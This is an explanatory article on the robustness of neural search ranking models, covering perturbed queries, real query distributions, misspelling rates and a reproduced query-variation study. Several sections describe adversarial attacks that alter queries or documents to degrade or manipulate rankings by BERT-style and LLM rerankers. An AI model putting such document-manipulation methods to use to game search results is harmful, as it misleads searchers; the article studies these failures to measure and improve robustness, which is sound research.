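# Adversarial examples and real user queries in the robustness of search ranking models

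## Ranking models, queries and adversarial examples

A search system takes a query, usually a few words that a person types, and returns documents from a collection in order of how well they seem to answer it. A ranking model determines this order by giving each document a score for the query. Many of today's ranking models are neural networks, and it is well documented that a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can produce a badly wrong output. Researchers have constructed many such inputs for search, some by altering the query and others by altering documents. How much these failures matter to a working search system depends on which queries people submit and how often.

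### From query to results page

A collection may hold millions of documents, too many for a search system to run a slow model on each one for every query. Systems therefore usually rank in a pipeline, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*. First-stage retrieval searches the whole collection with a fast method and keeps a small set of candidates. A slower and more accurate model, the reranker, then scores only those candidates, and the user sees the top of the resulting list. In one experiment in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the neural models reranked 100 candidates per query from a collection of more than three million web documents. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, lists Facebook Search and Walmart's product search among the production systems with several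 ranking stages.

If a misspelt query keeps the right document out of the candidate set during first-stage retrieval, no reranker can bring it back. A manipulated document must also get through first-stage retrieval before it can affect the reranker. In *Robust Information Retrieval*, a conference tutorial, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that existing attacks each target a single stage, and that it is hard to make one document effective against every stage.

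BM25, the standard formula for first-stage retrieval, dates from the 1990s and involves no neural network. It adds up a contribution from each query word that also occurs in the document. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give it as

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_t}{f_t+k_1\,(1-b+b\,\ell/L)},\qquad w_t=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

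where the sum runs over the words *t* that the query and the document share, *N* is the number of documents in the collection, *n_t* the number that contain *t*, *f_t* the number of times *t* occurs in document *d*, *ℓ* the length of *d*, and *L* the average length. The constants *k₁* and *b* are adjustable. Through the first factor, rare words count for more. The second factor grows with repetition but levels off: with *k₁* at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives 1.0, two give 1.375, ten give about 1.96, and no amount of repetition reaches 2.2. Apart from some trimming of word endings, the match has to be exact. Lin, Nogueira and Yates illustrate the limitation with a person who looks for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers". A misspelt query word fares no better, unless a document happens to contain the same misspelling.

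A cross-encoder joins the query and the document into one text, passes it through a neural network such as BERT (a language model that Google researchers trained on large amounts of text), and outputs one relevance score. Since the network processes both texts together, the query can affect how it represents each word of the document, and a synonym can count as a match. The full network must run once for every pair of query and document, so cross-encoders mostly serve as rerankers. BERT also splits words into fragments. Lin and colleagues give the example of "adversarial", which BERT's tokenizer cuts into four pieces with no particular meaning. A typing error can change the pieces, so the network may receive a quite different input even when a human reader sees just a typo. More recent pipelines also use large language models as rerankers. *Led to Mislead* (2026), a study of document attacks,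 targets models including RankZephyr, an open model that orders a list of candidates together instead of scoring them one at a time.

A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors separately, then ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The system can compute all the document vectors in advance and only the query's vector at search time, which keeps computation low enough for first-stage retrieval. Two texts with no words in common can still have similar vectors. But the model has to represent the whole query in one vector, so a change to the query can shift the scores of every document in the collection at once.

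### Scoring a ranked list

To say that a ranking has got worse, researchers need a number for its quality. A common choice is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and looks only at the first ten results, about what a desktop results page shows. Human assessors first grade documents for their relevance to the query, say from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). With *rel_i* for the grade of the document in position *i*,

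$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\mathrm{IDCG@10}}$$

IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible list for that query. Suppose the collection holds one document of grade 3, one of grade 2 and one of grade 1, and everything else is irrelevant. The model returns them in positions 1, 2 and 4. Then the documents in positions 1 and 3 swap places.

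| Position | Divisor | Grade before | Contribution | Grade after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 7.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.89 | 2 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 5 to 10 | 2.58 to 3.46 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| DCG@10 | | | 9.32 | | 5.82 |

The ideal list has grades 3, 2 and 1 at the top and a DCG@10 of 9.39, so the swap lowers nDCG@10 from 0.993 to 0.620. Swapping the documents in positions 4 and 10 instead would lower the score only to 0.978.

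Assessors cannot grade every document for every query, and evaluation programs normally treat an ungraded document as irrelevant. Lin and colleagues warn that a model can therefore score badly because it returns documents that nobody has judged. A changed query may well bring up such documents, in which case part of the measured drop is an artefact of the missing grades. nDCG@10 also does not distinguish a useless page from a planted one. If a manipulated document of grade 0 is put in position 3 of the first list, the score stays at 0.993. For manipulated documents, Wu and colleagues use other measures, including the share of queries for which the document in first place changes.

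### Adversarial examples with two places to attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output even though a person would see no difference that matters. A standard example is an image that a classifier mislabels after a few pixels are slightly altered. According to *RobustMask* (2025), a paper on defences, neural ranking models inherited this susceptibility. Attacks on search differ from attacks on images, however. Pixels can shift by a tiny numerical amount, whereas text changes by whole characters or words, so an edit has to preserve meaning instead of staying within a numerical distance. The attacker also has a different aim, which is to move a document higher in the results for some query. To do so, the document has to outscore its rivals for that query, however good or bad they are.

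The input to a ranking model also has two parts, and either can change while the other stays put.

A perturbed query is one that a researcher has altered to test the model, either by a random rule or by searching for changes that make the model fail. The test is valid only if the altered query still asks for the same thing, because a query that asks for something else should return different results. In a document-side attack, somebody changes a document or adds a new one, and the user's query stays exactly as typed. *One Word is Enough* (2026) reports that a single word can alter rankings. *Hypencoder Revisited* (2026), which tests a newer type of retrieval model, treats query changes and attacks on the document collection as tests of different kinds of failure. Most experiments cover only one of the two, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026).

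"Robustness" itself has several meanings in this literature. Wu and colleagues separate three:

- **Variance across queries.** A model with a good average can still do very badly on particular queries. Here the test queries resemble the training queries, and the quantity of interest is how widely the quality of the results varies among them.
- **Performance on unfamiliar data.** The queries or documents come from a different source or are of a different type than those in training. ColBERT, a neural model built on BERT, scored 30.2% lower on questions with numerical answers when its training questions had been about locations than when they had been numerical too. The effect can go the other way: training on questions about people made ColBERT 5.6% better on location questions than training on location questions did.
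- **Resistance to manipulation.** The researchers apply an attack to the queries or the documents and measure the quality of the results afterwards.

Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Wu and colleagues classify typing errors as manipulation because, they say, users may attack their own queries "unconsciously". In their tutorial, Liu and colleagues classify query variations (other ways of expressing the same information need) as unfamiliar data, and the formal definition of adversarial robustness in their longer survey covers only manipulated documents. The same clumsy query can therefore count as an attack in one paper and as unfamiliar data in another, and neither label shows whether anyone types it.

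### Two questions about real use

The main question about a perturbed query is whether a user would submit it. Swapping two neighbouring letters in "how long to boil an egg" might produce "how long to biol an egg", which anyone typing in a hurry could enter. Substituting synonyms might produce "how lengthy to seethe an ovum". That asks for roughly the same thing, but hardly anyone is likely to have ever searched for it. A model could fail on both, but only the first failure is likely to leave someone without an answer.

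For a changed document, the question is instead whether users' queries would bring up the manipulated version. A garden shop might rewrite its page about watering cans until it ranks first for "when to water tomatoes". The shop gains from this only to the extent that people submit that query, or others that lead to the same page. If the page falls to fortieth place for "how often do tomatoes need water", the large jump in rank for the first query brings the shop very few readers.

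Both questions are about probabilities. Let *p(q)* be the user query distribution: the probability that a query submitted to a given search system in a given period is *q*. Let *F(q)* be 1 if the model fails on *q* and 0 if it does not, by some fixed criterion such as an nDCG@10 below a chosen level. The average failure rate is then

$$\bar F=\sum_q p(q)\,F(q)$$

Wu and colleagues report the percentage of queries with no relevant document in the first ten results. On the web collection MS MARCO, they found 55.6% for BM25 and 42.5% for a BERT cross-encoder. These figures can overstate failure because each query in the collection has only one document marked as relevant, so a list of ten useful pages can count as a failure. The measure also weights every test query equally, so it fairly estimates the average failure rate only if the test queries are a random sample of submitted queries, with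 popular queries appearing as often as people type them.

A worst-case measure drops the probabilities of the changed queries. Let *A(q)* be the set of changes that the test allows, for instance every version of *q* with one typing error. The worst case for *q* is

$$W(q)=\max_{q'\in A(q)}F(q')$$

which equals 1 as soon as a single allowed version fails. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the egg query has 200 such versions and the model fails on exactly one. The worst case is 1, a failure. If one in 5,000 people who search for this in any spelling makes that particular error, the failure rate among them is 0.0002. Averaging *W(q)* over many queries does not repair the mismatch, because each failure then carries the weight of the original query and not that of the altered one that caused it.

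Papers do not always make clear which of the two they measure. Wu and colleagues introduce robustness as a concern with worst-case performance, yet their formula for resistance to manipulation is an average over queries after an attack and contains no maximum. What the number means depends on the attack they plug in. Random typing errors give something like an average over typing errors, while a search for the most harmful edit gives something close to *W(q)*. Liu and colleagues, in their survey, do write the document-side attack as a maximisation:

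$$\max_{\delta}\;\bigl(K-\pi_f(q,d\oplus \delta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,d\oplus \delta)\bigr)$$

The attacker looks for the edit *δ* to document *d* that gives the best position *π* for query *q* under model *f*, with a bonus, weighted by *λ*, for similarity to the original text. *K* is the number of top results considered. The formula covers a single query and does not account for how many people submit it.

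It is still reasonable to care about the worst case, because the average failure rate gives a failed search about a drug interaction no more weight than one about eggs. Liu and colleagues name medical retrieval among the uses where robustness matters most, and Wu and colleagues add that a good average is no consolation to people whose queries fail. For perturbed queries, though, the worst case is an odd measure, since nobody in ordinary use is trying to produce it. A person who deliberately typed the most damaging version of a query would spoil only their own results.

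Documents are another matter. Website owners have commercial reasons to look for the edit that works best, so the maximum over edits describes something that people try to achieve. They do not choose the queries, however; users do. The natural measure therefore combines a worst case over documents with an average over queries:

$$\max_{d'}\sum_q p(q)\,G(q,d')$$

where *G(q,d′)* is 1 if the manipulated document *d′* appears among the first ten results for *q*, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the document's exposure, the share of submitted queries for which it appears near the top. Like the average failure rate, it cannot be worked out without some estimate of *p(q)*, which means knowing what people type and how often.

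## What users type into search systems

Query logs provide the most direct evidence on *p(q)*. They record the queries a search system receives, usually with the time, a user identifier and the results the user clicked. The system's operator can use them to count how often people submitted a particular query in a given period. Outsiders mostly lack access to these logs because search histories are private and commercially valuable, so they rely on a handful of released logs, summary figures published by companies, and queries that researchers paid people to write.

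### A few common queries and a very long tail

In 2006 the internet company AOL released three months of searches by several hundred thousand users, with their names replaced by numbers. AOL soon withdrew the file, and reporters then identified a woman from the content of her searches. Copies have circulated among researchers ever since. On his blog, the search engineer Hugh Williams calculated the share of searches in the log that the most popular queries accounted for. The second and third most popular, "ebay" and "yahoo", each made up about 0.4%. The last column below is calculated from his figures by division.

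| Popularity rank of the query | Share of all searches | Average searches per million for one such query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 11 to 100 | 3% | 330 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 5% | 56 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 24% | 0.27 |
| Beyond 1,000,000 | 42% | under 0.27 |

Beyond the 100 most frequent queries, the average frequency of a query falls about sixfold with each tenfold step down in rank. Each tenfold band of ranks still accounts for more searches than the one above it, because it contains ten times as many queries. Two thirds of all searches in the log fell outside the top 100,000 queries. A failure on one rare query therefore barely affects the average failure rate, but a type of failure that affects rare queries in general could dominate it. A random sample from the list of distinct queries would consist almost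 entirely of rare ones, so it is not the representative sample needed to measure the average failure rate.

However long a log runs, people keep typing queries that are not in it. Suppose that people drew their queries independently from a distribution that never changed. The probability that the next query is missing from a log of *n* earlier ones would then be

$$U_n=\sum_q p(q)\,\bigl(1-p(q)\bigr)^n$$

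A query with a probability of one in a billion has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of a billion searches, and a long tail contains many such queries. Still, *U_n* can only fall as the log grows. Google's reported share of queries it had never seen before fell from 25% in 2007 to 15% in 2013, and was still 15% in 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). In 2025 John Mueller of Google told an audience in New York that he would have expected people to end up asking the same things over and over, yet each recalculation gave about 15%, according to a reporter's notes in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that an attendee at a Google event in Milan posted the same number in June 2026.

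Mueller explained that life is not static, which implies that the distribution of queries changes over time. New products, people and events prompt queries that nobody had a reason to type before. Misspellings probably contribute too. Google reports that many misspelled queries appear only once, and if it compares exact strings, a new typo in an old query counts as a new query. Google does not explain its method in any of these accounts, so the 15% figure is best treated as approximate. Even so, it is large enough that a perturbed query's absence from a log is only weak evidence that nobody would type it.

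Other people can also influence what users type, as *Where Do Queries Come From?* (Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) discusses. An organisation can word its documents and social media posts so that readers pick up a phrase and later search for it, and on a niche topic its own pages may be nearly the only ones that match. One study the paper cites, of people with a conservative Christian worldview who researched political claims online, found queries where changing one word could shift the results from right-wing to left-wing content. That study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how many searches such nudging affects. Such nudging still complicates the idea of exposure, because someone who manipulates a document can try to raise *p(q)* for a query as well as the document's rank for it.

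### Keywords and full questions

Papers on robustness often justify their tests with figures about real queries. For example, Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024), in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*, write that about 70% of information-seeking queries to web search engines are keyword queries rather than fully formed questions, and that up to 26% of queries contain typos. Both figures come from older studies of particular systems.

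*Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks*, by the Microsoft researchers White, Richardson and Yih (2015), uses the log of a commercial web search engine. The log covers English queries from the United States between November 2011 and January 2013, with bot traffic removed. The researchers counted a query as a question if it ended in a question mark or began with a word such as "who", "how", "does" or "should", and 3.18% of queries qualified. They then drew 1,000 search sessions at random and had ten judges per session decide what the user wanted from the first query. In 10.3% of sessions, the judges decided that the user wanted to learn something specific, as in "how many calories are in a cup of flour". If 10.3% of queries seek an answer and only 3.2% are phrased as questions, about 70% of answer-seeking queries must be keywords.

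So the 70% is a ratio between two measurements, one on the full log and one on 1,000 sessions. Sampling error in the second alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 62% to 74%, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately. The ratio also applies to only a small part of the traffic. Judges classified 31.8% of the queries as informational in the broad sense, which includes general reading about a topic. By the same reasoning, around nine in ten of those were keywords. "Information-seeking" could easily be read to mean this wider group, in which case 70% is too low. Almost 97% of all queries in the log were not phrased as questions.

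Of the sampled queries, 54.4% were navigational, meaning that the user wanted a particular website. Earlier studies had found between 11% and 24.5%. In a longer technical report, White and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase, including the rise of sites such as Facebook and YouTube and their own decision to look only at the first query of each session. Users who want a particular site tend to have short sessions, so first queries over-represent them. The share of queries that were questions also rose, from 2.34% in a log that ended in July 2011 to 3.18% in the later one. These estimates cover one search engine's users in one country more than a decade ago.

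When White and colleagues compared keyword queries with questions, the search engines of the time evidently handled both about equally well on average. They asked crowd workers to write both forms for the same 103 answer-seeking tasks, submitted the queries to two commercial search engines, and had other workers rate the top three results. The average nDCG was 0.471 for keywords and 0.465 for questions on one engine, and 0.493 and 0.487 on the other. These differences were not statistically significant, even though the questions people typed into the logged engine averaged 7.4 words and keyword queries with the same kind of intent averaged 3.8.

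### How often people misspell

Hagen and colleagues attribute the 26% to *Mining longitudinal web queries* (Wang, Berry and Yang, 2003), a study of 541,920 queries submitted to the website of the University of Tennessee at Knoxville between May 1997 and May 2001. The users were presumably mostly students and staff, and search boxes did not yet complete words for them. Later sources state the figure more broadly. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) gives it as the rate for "academic search engines", and in their conference slides Hagen and colleagues omit the "up to" and give 26% for queries in general.

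Published misspelling rates are lower for web search. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* gives a rate of 10 to 15%, and up to 20% for rare queries, based on studies from 2002 to 2009. In October 2020 Google reported that one in ten queries every day is misspelled. The *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017* contains 54,772 hand-checked web queries and lists alternative spellings for 9,171 of them, or 17%. An alternative spelling is not always a correction. Google points out that "gobbledygook", for example, has two accepted forms. Google's figure covers far more searches than the others, but the company does not define a misspelling. A rate of 10 to 15% is a reasonable working assumption for web search, but it may not hold for a shop, hospital or university site.

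Users' spelling errors also follow patterns. Google distinguishes slips of the finger from guesses at a word the user cannot spell, and it has seen more than 10,000 variants of queries like "YouTube" that come from slips alone. Many slips replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, while guesses tend to follow the sound of the word. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, which describes a spelling corrector for the product search of the software company HubSpot, reports that imitating human error patterns gave better training data than the usual random noise. A test that adds random typos to queries can therefore match the overall rate of misspelling and still contain many errors that people rarely make.

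A misspelled query may also never reach the ranking model. Google's system immediately shows results for the corrected query when it has high confidence in the correction, and at lower confidence it suggests the correction and waits for the user to accept it. In such a system, misspellings are rarer among the queries that reach the ranking model than among those users type. An experiment that feeds typos directly into a ranking model represents a search system without spelling correction, or the queries that the corrector misses.

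### One information need in many wordings

Search logs record what people typed but not what they wanted. To collect queries for known needs, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2016), in *UQV100*, took 100 topics from the 2013 and 2014 Web Tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and wrote a short "backstory" for each. In one, the reader has heard about a cheap computer called the Raspberry Pi, is thinking of buying one and wonders what it costs. The 263 crowd workers read backstories, wrote the query they would use for each, and estimated how many useful documents they would need to read. They wrote 10,835 queries, about 108 per topic. After the researchers standardized the format and corrected the spelling, 5,764 distinct queries remained, about 58 per topic.

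People expressed even a simple need in a variety of ways. Alaofi and colleagues report that 108 people who wanted to cook beef Stroganoff for a dinner party produced 19 different queries, ignoring differences in capitals, spelling and word endings. This variety matters for evaluation because, in an earlier experiment of the same kind that Alaofi and colleagues summarise, wording affected the quality of results more than topic or ranking algorithm did.

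What UQV100 can represent becomes clearer if the user query distribution is split into needs and wordings. With *p(n)* for the probability that a searcher has information need *n*, and *p(q | n)* for the probability that someone with that need types *q*,

$$p(q)=\sum_n p(n)\,p(q\mid n)$$

UQV100 samples *p(q | n)* for 100 needs. It has no information about *p(n)*, because the organisers chose the topics and collected about the same number of queries for each. The list of distinct queries also omits how often workers submitted each one. The average is about two submissions per distinct query, but some queries were submitted many times and others only once. A robustness score that averages over the distinct queries therefore treats the most common and the rarest phrasings as equally likely. Correcting this requires the original counts.

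UQV100 also cannot be used to measure how often people misspell queries, because Bailey and colleagues ran the queries through Bing's spelling service. Alaofi and colleagues note that people are less curious about the results when somebody else has supplied the information need, which probably changes how they search. The backstory can also give workers words they would otherwise have to find themselves. For example, a worker who reads "Raspberry Pi" does not have to describe a small computer without naming it. Hagen and colleagues point out that UQV100 queries written for the same backstory are not guaranteed to have the same meaning, and Penha and colleagues judged that 43% of the differences between pairs of its queries changed the meaning.

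UQV100 is still hard to replace. Penha and colleagues knew of no other public collection with many wordings of each information need, and Alaofi and colleagues, who included smaller and older collections, found only a handful. If a perturbed query resembles one in UQV100, at least one person would plausibly type it. A lack of resemblance is much weaker evidence that nobody would, because only about a hundred people contributed queries for each topic.

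### Benchmark queries are a selection

Most robustness experiments alter queries from a benchmark, so the original queries limit which users the results can represent. Benchmarks usually contain one query per information need. *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* (2025) attributes this to convenience, because it keeps the work of judging documents manageable and gives researchers a consistent, reusable test. The paper traces awareness of the problem back to the 1970s.

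The benchmarks also select by type of query. Microsoft drew the queries of MS MARCO from Bing's logs and removed those that did not ask a question. TREC's Deep Learning track took its test queries from MS MARCO. Penha and colleagues and Hagen and colleagues both use the 2019 edition, which has 43 test queries. Microsoft evidently filtered by what a query asks rather than by its grammar, since the examples that Penha and colleagues print include "define visceral" and "right pelvic pain causes" as well as "what is theraderm used for". Hagen and colleagues describe the original queries as well-formed, but one of them, "what is durable medical equipment consist of", contains an error before anyone perturbs it.

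In White and colleagues' sessions, over half of the first queries were for a particular website, and about a tenth were for a specific answer. These percentages give only a rough idea of how much traffic MS MARCO's filter leaves out, because the log is old and the judges' categories don't match the filter. Still, a result on these benchmarks probably applies to a minority of web searches. A model that fails on altered questions may still return YouTube for nearly everyone looking for it.

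ANTIQUE, the second benchmark in both studies, takes its questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where people ask other people questions. White and colleagues found hardly any difference between questions they requested for a search engine and questions they requested for anyone, so the wording may matter little. The subjects are more of a concern, because people have reason to ask strangers when a search engine has not helped or when they want an opinion. The 200 ANTIQUE queries in these experiments are real questions, but people may never have typed them into a search engine.

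Two larger samples of real queries come from Microsoft. ORCAS links Bing queries to the documents that users clicked, and the more recent MS MARCO Web Search includes queries in many languages. Both have far better coverage than 43 test queries. To protect users' privacy, however, Microsoft left rarely submitted queries out of both. Both also depend on clicks, so they omit searches that ended without a click on a document in the collection, which is more likely when a search goes badly. The AOL log includes rare queries, but it dates from 2006, and AOL tried to withdraw it. Leaving out rare queries is a particular problem for studying altered queries, since a query with unusual wording or a unique typo is rare almost by definition.

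### AI assistants and queries that software writes

Most of the figures so far are for search systems that return a list of links. Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* (2026) covers AI Mode, which opened to American users in May 2025, answers in continuous text and lets people ask follow-up questions. According to Google, the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional search query. The most common first word is "what", followed by "how", "I", "is" and "can". More than one search in six uses voice, images or other non-text input. Follow-up queries in the United States have grown by more than 40% a month on average.

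Google's examples include "I hate cardio. Give me a routine that avoids it but still works." This query contains a complaint, a request and a condition that excludes the most obvious match for its rarest word, "cardio". It has little in common with a four-word keyword query, and a benchmark of single questions does not cover it either. Google also reports rapid growth in queries that begin with "which one". In a conversation, such a query can depend on everything that came before it, so the same words can reflect quite different needs, and a distribution over isolated queries no longer describes what the system has to answer. Voice search adds another source of error, because speech recognisers confuse words that sound alike rather than swapping letters.

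These numbers come from Google, which has a product to promote and does not give the length of a traditional query in words for comparison. Its figures on particular words and topics are proportions within a random sample of searches, and the underlying data are not public. People who choose AI Mode may also differ from those who stay with ordinary search, or they may use it for their more complicated requests. Some independent support for the direction of the change comes from Search Engine Land's *Google Ads data shows query length shift post-AI Mode* (2026), in which an advertising analyst finds that a move from short keyword searches to longer, more conversational ones has accelerated in Google's advertising data. Such data over-represent searches that advertisers will pay for.

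The steady 15% share of new queries is puzzling, because longer queries can be worded in more ways, as Alaofi and colleagues observe. One would expect the share to rise, and Mueller said he had imagined it would. AI Mode had been open for a year by the time of the Milan event. Perhaps the 15% refers only to traditional searches, or rounding hides a modest change, but Google's public statements do not settle the question.

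Ranking models now receive some queries written by software. Posts from Milan collected by Search Engine Roundtable describe fan-out, in which Google's system generates several sub-searches for a complex query, runs them in parallel and combines the results. Google's AI Mode report has figures on what people enter but none on the sub-searches, so their length, wording and error rate remain unknown outside the company. A language model is unlikely to pass a user's typing error on to the index, but it may write long and unusual phrasings that would be rare in any log of human queries. Some perturbed queries that look implausible for a person could therefore be ordinary input from a machine. The exposure of manipulated documents also depends on which sub-searches the software generates, as well as on what people ask.

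## Perturbed queries: random variations and optimised attacks

Researchers perturb queries in two ways. They can apply a rule once to each query, such as swapping two letters, and report how far the average score falls. Or they can produce many changed versions of each query and keep the one that harms the ranking most. The results aren't directly comparable, even though both kinds of study report a drop in nDCG@10 or a share of failed queries. A model can withstand nine random changes out of ten and still fail most optimised attacks, because the attack needs only one harmful version to succeed.

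### How people's queries differ

Penha and colleagues wanted to generate variations that users might type, so they began with UQV100, a collection of queries that crowd workers wrote for 100 described needs. It contains about 365,000 pairs of queries for the same need. Three of the researchers independently sorted 100 random pairs by how the two queries differed, then compared their groups and merged them into five categories. They added misspelling as a sixth because the collection's queries had already been through Bing's spelling corrector. They then labelled another 550 pairs to see how common each category was.

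| Category | Example of a pair | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "cures for a bald spot" / "cures for baldness" | 32.9% |
| Broader or narrower | "american civil war" / "number of battles in south carolina during civil war" | 26.3% |
| Question or keywords ("naturality") | "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease" / "zinc wilson's disease" | 18.1% |
| Different aspect | "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" / "signs of spider bite" | 17.0% |
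| Word order | "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" / "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" | 5.7% |
| Misspelling | "raspberry pi" / "raspeberry pi" | not measured |

Naturality is listed in the paper's text as the most common of the categories that preserve meaning, at 33%, but in the paper's table that share belongs to paraphrasing, with 215 of 653 labels. The percentages above are based on the table. The two categories were hard to tell apart. On the 25 pairs that all three researchers labelled, agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and they disagreed most about naturality and paraphrasing.

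These shares describe how two people's queries for the same need differ. Neither query is the original, so the 5.7% for word order is not the rate at which searchers scramble their queries. In the example from UQV100, somebody moved "treatment" to the front and left the name of the disease intact, whereas a program that swaps two words at random will often break up such a phrase.

### Ten generators and the validity of their output

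Penha and colleagues excluded the two categories that change a query's meaning and built ten generators for the other four. They applied each generator once to all 43 test queries from TREC-DL-2019 (the 2019 edition of TREC's Deep Learning track) and all 200 from ANTIQUE, which gave 2,430 variations. BM25 then retrieved 100 candidates for each query, and neural models reranked them.

The next table combines the validity counts for both benchmarks and gives nDCG@10 on TREC-DL-2019 for three of the seven ranking models. T5, a pretrained language model like BERT, is used as a ranking model and, with different training, in two of the generators.

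| Category | Generator | Valid outputs | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original query | | 0.480 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Misspelling | Swap neighbouring letters | 99.6% | 0.275 | 0.416 | 0.495 |
| Misspelling | Substitute a random character | 92.2% | 0.231 | 0.328 | 0.396 |
| Misspelling | Substitute a nearby key | 98.4% | 0.244 | 0.387 | 0.446 |
| Naturality | Delete words such as "what", "is" and "of" | 97.1% | 0.478 | 0.639 | 0.687 |
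| Naturality | Shorten with T5 | 70.4% | 0.422 | 0.536 | 0.571 |
| Word order | Swap two random words | 100% | 0.480 | 0.635 | 0.697 |
| Paraphrasing | Translate into German and back | 47.7% | 0.396 | 0.547 | 0.606 |
| Paraphrasing | Rephrase with T5 | 53.9% | 0.472 | 0.640 | 0.705 |
| Paraphrasing | Substitute the nearest word in a vector space | 62.1% | 0.353 | 0.472 | 0.560 |
| Paraphrasing | Substitute the first synonym in WordNet, a lexical database | 35.8% | 0.349 | 0.447 | 0.545 |

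Only some of the validity rates rest on human judgement. Penha and colleagues counted every misspelling and every word swap as valid unless the output was identical to the input. For the other generators, they read each pair and judged whether the meaning had survived and whether the change belonged to the intended category. The 100% for word order is therefore an assumption. It covers "medical is durable what equipment consist of", which a reader can decode but few people would type. Substituting a random character can also turn one word into another, so "how long to soil an egg" would count as a valid misspelling of "how long to boil an egg".

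The paraphrasing generators could have a low rate of valid outputs for two reasons. Sometimes they changed the meaning, as when a synonym generator turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Sometimes the T5 paraphraser or the translation model returned the query unchanged, which the researchers also counted as invalid. At a rate of 54%, the other 46% may therefore include unchanged queries as well as queries with a different meaning. The validity judgements may also have been lenient. Penha and colleagues list "what is sustainable medical equipment" as a valid variation of a question about durable medical equipment, and Hagen and colleagues, who reprint the examples, warn that some may be invalid.

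Adding up the valid variations from each generator gives 1,840, or 76% of the total. The paper reports 2,040, and the difference of 200 equals the number of original queries in ANTIQUE.

### What the average losses consist of

Averaged over the seven ranking models, misspellings lowered nDCG@10 by 0.25 on TREC-DL-2019 and by 0.08 on ANTIQUE. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.08 and 0.03 respectively, and naturality changes by 0.05 and 0.03. Changes in word order lowered it by less than 0.01 on TREC-DL-2019. Over all valid variations, the models lost 20.6% of their original score on TREC-DL-2019 and 19.2% on ANTIQUE. None of the query variation generators significantly improved any model.

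Misspellings reduce scores by about 44% on TREC-DL-2019 and 28% on ANTIQUE. This relative gap is smaller than the absolute one because the original scores are much lower on ANTIQUE. Penha and colleagues suggest that query length explains the remaining gap. Queries average 5.5 words on TREC-DL-2019 and 10.5 on ANTIQUE, so a typo in one word leaves more of an ANTIQUE query intact. Hagen and colleagues caution against such comparisons because the two benchmarks also differ in their documents and in how people graded them.

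The effect of a typo also depends on which word it hits. In "what is theraderm used for", only "theraderm" identifies what the user is looking for. Misspelling it as "thrraderm" took BERT's nDCG@10 from 1 to 0. An error in "used" would have left the product name intact. An average over random typos combines such failures with errors that make hardly any difference, in proportions that depend on how many important words the test queries contain.

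Much of the loss occurs before reranking. With misspelt queries, BM25 found on average 25% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results and 48% in its first 1,000. When Penha and colleagues ran BM25 on the original query and gave only the neural model the changed one, the average loss fell from 20% to 9%. Over half of the reported loss therefore comes from first-stage retrieval, which in these experiments used a word-matching formula without a spelling corrector.

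They also checked whether missing relevance grades could explain the losses. The number of judged documents in the first ten results rose slightly, by 4.3% on TREC-DL-2019 and 0.4% on ANTIQUE, so missing grades are unlikely to explain the average drop, although they may still matter for individual queries.

Swapping words had little effect on average, partly because BM25 ignores word order and its ranking cannot change. But BERT and T5 also lost only 0.010 and 0.003, so a scrambled query worked almost as well for them as a grammatical one. BERT and the other rerankers based on pretrained language models lost more than BM25 when questions became keywords (0.05 compared with 0.03 on TREC-DL-2019). Penha and colleagues take this as a slight preference for natural language. Such a preference would suit web search poorly, because people looking for information there mostly type keywords.

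Some variations helped, since the benchmark query is only one of several possible wordings and sometimes a poor one. Back-translation turned "what is sosiology" into "what is sociology" and raised BERT's nDCG@10 by 0.47. Deleting the first two words of "who is robert gray" raised it by 0.34.

### What changed in the reproduction

Hagen and colleagues reran the experiment for BERT and T5 and found that BERT's training data had included the test questions. The 200 ANTIQUE test queries came from a part of ANTIQUE's official training set that a software library reserves for validation, but Penha and colleagues had trained BERT on the full set. Without those questions in the training data, BERT's nDCG@10 on the original queries fell from 0.42 to 0.29. T5, which had not been trained on ANTIQUE, stayed at 0.33.

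The error inflated BERT's scores but probably had little effect on the estimate of its fragility. Swapping neighbouring letters lowered BERT's score by about 32% in the original experiment and by about 34% in the reproduction. The error did affect the comparison with T5 on ANTIQUE, where BERT was ahead in the original experiment but behind in the reproduction.

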